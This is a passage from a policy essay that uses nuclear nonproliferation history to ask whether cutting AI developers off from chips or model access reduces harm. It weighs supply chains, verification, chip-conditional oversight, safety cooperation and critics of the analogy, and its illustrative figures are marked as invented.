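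On these figures, a six-month delay leaves harm unchanged if software companies need ten months to fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. If they need two years, the same delay leaves average capability at 0.75, and harm rises from 0.08 to 0.15. A supplier that cuts off a developer without helping defenders may therefore lose most of the benefit.

### How AI developers differ from states

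In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares how many companies can supply each technology and finds that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated.

| Quantity | State seeking nuclear weapons | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative suppliers | 6 to 59 makers worldwide for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls | One to three companies at many steps in making chips, but several vendors of models |
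| Time to replace the input | Months for uranium, years for reactor engineering | Days for a model account, years for advanced chips |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium | Anyone who has the weights can copy them almost for free |
| Visibility | Making the material usually leaves traces | Very large data centres are visible, small experiments are not |
| Supplier's legal power | Contracts, treaties and export law | Strong over a company at home, weak over one abroad |
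| Period in which delay matters | Decades | Months or a few years for a given ability |

Whether an AI developer is easier to cut off than a state depends on what is withheld. Chips are harder to replace than most nuclear equipment, but access to a model is easier to replace than almost anything in the nuclear trade. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including how long a country would take to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI capability. Those times largely determine how far capability falls after a cut-off, and reliable estimates of them would be more useful than most of the general debate about chip controls.

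Researchers disagree about how much of AI development outsiders can see. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes it as "fundamentally unverifiable", since developers can train in secret and copy weights instantly. It adds that no one can test for a dangerous ability until someone has built the system. Barnett and Scher think outsiders can probably see a good deal at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change. Hatz describes a study by Baker, who argues that governments could make checking AI about as manageable as checking nuclear arms if they focused on the chips. That approach could plausibly work for training at the largest scale, but it does little to reveal misuse of a finished model, which needs far fewer chips.

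Prestige could weaken deterrence in AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that nuclear weapons bring both stigma and prestige, whereas leading in AI brings prestige, so restraint looks like weakness. A government that sees a rival's developer punished may admire the developer or decide it needs its own supply of chips. In the model, the punishment would then raise others' chance of starting instead of lowering it.

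### Domestic, foreign and state-backed companies

A cut-off need not end oversight of a company in the supplier's own country, because the government can still inspect the company, demand documents, impose fines and go to court. The American suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 even led to more government testing. With a foreign company, the government may have only the rights in a contract or an export licence.

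More invented figures show how much this matters. The last column is the product of the other three, and a result below 1 means the cut-off reduces harm.

| Partner | Capability left | Change in chance of misuse | Change in chance of missing it | Harm compared with continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company, still open to inspection | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| Foreign company that leaves a vendor that monitored it | × 0.8 | × 1.1 | × 1.5 | × 1.32 |
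| Foreign company whose chips nobody inspected | × 0.7 | × 1.1 | × 1 | × 0.77 |
| State-backed company whose chips nobody inspected | × 0.9 | × 1.25 | × 1 | × 1.13 |

A supplier that never saw how a company used its chips loses no oversight by stopping deliveries. This makes chip denial look better than withdrawing a monitored service, even when both reduce capability by the same amount. It is also a reason to ask for oversight before cutting anyone off, since continuing to supply chips might be safer if the seller could inspect how they were used.

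A government that backs a company can pay for its losses, build it power stations and find it chips, so a cut-off hurts the company less. The government may also want the dangerous capability for itself, in which case pressure on the company achieves little unless it also affects the officials who back it. But state backing can also help the supplier, because the government can restrain its developer if it has a reason to. China's regulator was already questioning DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that had reached an American company.

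State support can't replace an input that no friendly supplier makes in large enough numbers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner discussed a reported plan to sell hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates have plenty of money, but a US refusal could still have set them back years, because China has been short of AI chips itself. Companies that want such sales argue that China will make the same offer if the United States refuses. Toner and her interviewer dismissed this, saying that China could not make the chips. That was too strong, since Huawei does make AI chips.

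A government can also abuse its strong legal power over a domestic company by using a cut-off to punish it for a dispute that has little to do with hidden work. A California court found that this had happened when it ruled against one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. If companies expect to be punished however they behave, the threat of a cut-off will not make them more careful.

### Condemn, strike or assist

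In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996), Feaver and Niou examine what the United States should do about a country that seeks nuclear weapons despite the rules. The United States can keep condemning the programme and hope the country gives it up, attack it, or accept that the country will have the bomb and help make its weapons safe. They argue that denying such countries critical materials makes those that persist more likely to end up with unsafe arsenals.

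Their models identify three things that should determine the choice:

- American preferences: whether the United States is a "purist" about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons or a "pragmatist" who will accept some spread to reduce other dangers.
- The kind of country: its size, how friendly it is to the United States and how much risk it will tolerate.
- The stage of the programme: before the country has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, or after full deployment.

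They treat conflict with a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what kind of opponent it faces and tries to influence what the other believes. North Korea most wants to deter even an American government that is willing to attack, while the United States most wants to stop even a North Korean government that is willing to risk deploying. A cut-off is partly a signal. An American government that stops fuel deliveries may look more willing to attack, which could frighten a cautious opponent into stopping and a bold one into deploying sooner.

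The stage of the programme may be the most useful of the three for AI. Before a developer has trained a dangerous model, withholding chips can delay it. While the model exists only on the developer's servers, the supplier might do better to keep access and press for stronger safeguards. After the developer publishes the weights, cutting it off can affect only its next model, and the supplier can do more good by helping defenders. Pakistan's experience fits this reasoning, since the United States waived penalties early and enforced them when it was too late.

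Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, four American officers at Harvard, make the case for assistance in more detail in their draft *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (1996). They would offer technical help to secure warheads, training for guards, and advice on preventing unauthorised use, but only to countries that already had the bomb. They point to an aircraft crash in North Carolina that they say triggered five of the six devices needed for a nuclear explosion. A new nuclear state might have similar accidents while it learned, and the United States could shorten that period by sharing its experience.

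The officers also hope that assistance would give the United States leverage to slow or reverse the programme later. That hope looks optimistic, since Pakistan accepted American help with its nuclear security without letting Americans visit its sites. The officers acknowledge the objection that assistance may encourage others to build a bomb. In the model, if ten onlookers each become 0.02 more likely to start because they expect help afterwards, expected harm rises by 0.04. To offset this, assistance would have to reduce the expected harm from the partner's own arsenal by at least as much.

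An attack on an AI developer would probably be sabotage. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries hold back AI progress by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. For this to work, developers' security would have to be good enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but poor enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. Keeping security within that narrow range would be hard, and a cut-off could make it harder by moving the work to places the rival can't watch or reach.

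### Sharing safety technology with a rival

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, some of which failed. According to Hatz's summary of Ding's 2024 work, success depended largely on how complicated the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. One government can explain a simple safeguard to another on paper, but a complicated one requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, and each side then risks exposing its secrets.

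Ding applies this to AI, including to a proposed equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A developer could fairly easily tell a rival which kinds of request a model should refuse, but explaining how to make the refusals hard to get around might require the developer to reveal how its own model works. A cut-off that also ends contact between engineers would destroy some of the trust that this help needs, and lifting the cut-off later may not restore that trust quickly.

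Safety help can also increase risk. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner, which can raise total risk. If a cut-off developer is holding back a model because it fears the model's behaviour, help in controlling the model could remove the main reason for delay.

Siegfried Hecker's favourable account, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), credits cooperation with helping China build a modern system for regulating nuclear power and better protect its nuclear material. Cooperation also let Americans see more of China's nuclear programme. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accepted an invitation to return to China on condition that he could visit its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew, whom Hecker describes as the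 first Westerner to go there, walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock because American scientists wanted to know how the ground would carry the shock of an explosion.

But cooperation did not quickly make China a careful supplier. The two countries signed their science agreement in January 1979, and about four years later China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design. China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Hecker notes that China is now moving towards a nuclear arsenal close to those of the United States and Russia. Cooperation may have improved China's habits over several decades, but other changes in the country could explain much of the improvement.

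Official cooperation on nuclear security has since lapsed. China and the United States opened a training centre outside Beijing ten years ago, and it hosted another meeting of experts from the two countries in July 2026. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting, says strategic competition has derailed talks between the governments. Such meetings preserve some personal contacts, but the experts can't promise each other access to anything.

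### Making chips conditional on oversight

Several proposals would use control over chips to increase oversight, rather than simply to deny access. Belfield suggests an international agency that would check whether each country properly regulates its frontier developers. Under a companion "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. Governments could start by registering each chip under a unique identity, then track chips from owner to owner with random audits, and later build security features into the chips.

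The same idea could work inside a country. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to gather enough chips for a frontier training run. This would give developers a reason to be open, unlike the present American controls, which depend mainly on where a company is based. A supplier could also resume supplying chips as soon as a country met the conditions.

It would be hard to persuade rivals that the conditions were fair. Hatz recounts how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rejected it. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. China and the United States have no comparable agreement about which AI capabilities are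 too dangerous to spread.

Belfield also assumes that the best models will still need vast amounts of computing power. He accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better methods greatly reduced that need, or if developers could spread training across many smaller sites. Even if he is right about the best models, a register of large clusters would not stop someone misusing an older model on a few ordinary chips.

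### The case against using nuclear evidence

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. Governments could begin by watching large enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that AI is similar because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability drops quickly after the first model reaches it. Within a couple of years, a task that once needed a world-class cluster may run on a good gaming laptop. Nuclear suppliers never faced such a rapid fall in costs, so their success in delaying weapons programmes is a poor guide to what cutting off an AI developer would achieve.

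The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that states can match the best models within months. Governments that still tried to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would need ever more intrusive powers, such as licences for publishing models or limits on where researchers may travel. A breakthrough that made training cheap could then defeat these controls all at once. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments worked on resilience, for example by paying people to report software flaws and helping hospitals and schools fix them.

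*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who gets a capability becomes less practical as more companies can build it, and that the controls also block useful work. By contrast, a supplier that cuts off a nuclear programme rarely deprives thousands of harmless users of the same material.

These critics are right about fixed abilities, but their argument is weaker for the best models. Toner says hers does not apply to those models, and she considers chip controls much more realistic for limiting how many companies can build the largest clusters. Kapoor and Narayanan treat such controls as a modest measure over which reasonable people can disagree. They also base some of their confidence on older tools for finding software flaws, which were free to everyone and ended up helping defenders. Recent models have broken into a simulated company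 network from start to finish without human help, which those tools could not do. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the models could break into a well-guarded company's network, but the history of the older tools may still be less reassuring than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest.

A deeper problem is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the nuclear cases contain no example of the final harm. They show who acquired the capability, who passed it on and what inspectors could see, but they provide almost no evidence on how cutting off a partner changes the chance that it will use what it has. The rise in that chance from 0.2 to 0.25 in the model is purely an assumption. AI misuse, by contrast, already includes frequent hacking and fraud by people with no army to deter or territory to defend.

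The cases are also few and closely connected. China received Soviet help, Pakistan probably received a Chinese bomb design, and Libya received that design from Khan. Counting these as separate tests overstates the evidence. Hatz quotes similar warnings from researchers who use nuclear history, including that this history happened only once and nobody can rerun it with a different decision.

Some defences of the nuclear comparison do not answer this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main comparison for military AI, partly because the AI community already shares intuitions about nuclear deterrence and because adding others would fragment the argument. Those are good reasons for explaining an idea in nuclear terms, but they don't make a prediction about AI more likely to be true. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*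 (2025) is more cautious. It likens AI to nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but warns that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI because it spreads much faster.

Hatz gives a better defence of the nuclear comparison. She finds that many researchers use nuclear history to identify what could go wrong or to describe a strategic problem precisely, and neither use requires the technologies to be closely alike. On that view, the nuclear evidence on delay should count for little in AI, because it depends on metals, factories and decades of engineering. The evidence on threats, broken promises and the fear of confessing should apply better, at least to state-backed developers, because it depends on how people in governments behave. It probably applies less well to a company, whose owners can sell it and whose staff can leave.

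AI vendors could also collect evidence that nuclear suppliers never had. A large vendor closes thousands of accounts a year, while the United States cut off a handful of governments in half a century. The vendor could record how many banned users return, how soon, and whether their requests become more dangerous. To learn about those who never return, it would have to compare records with its competitors.
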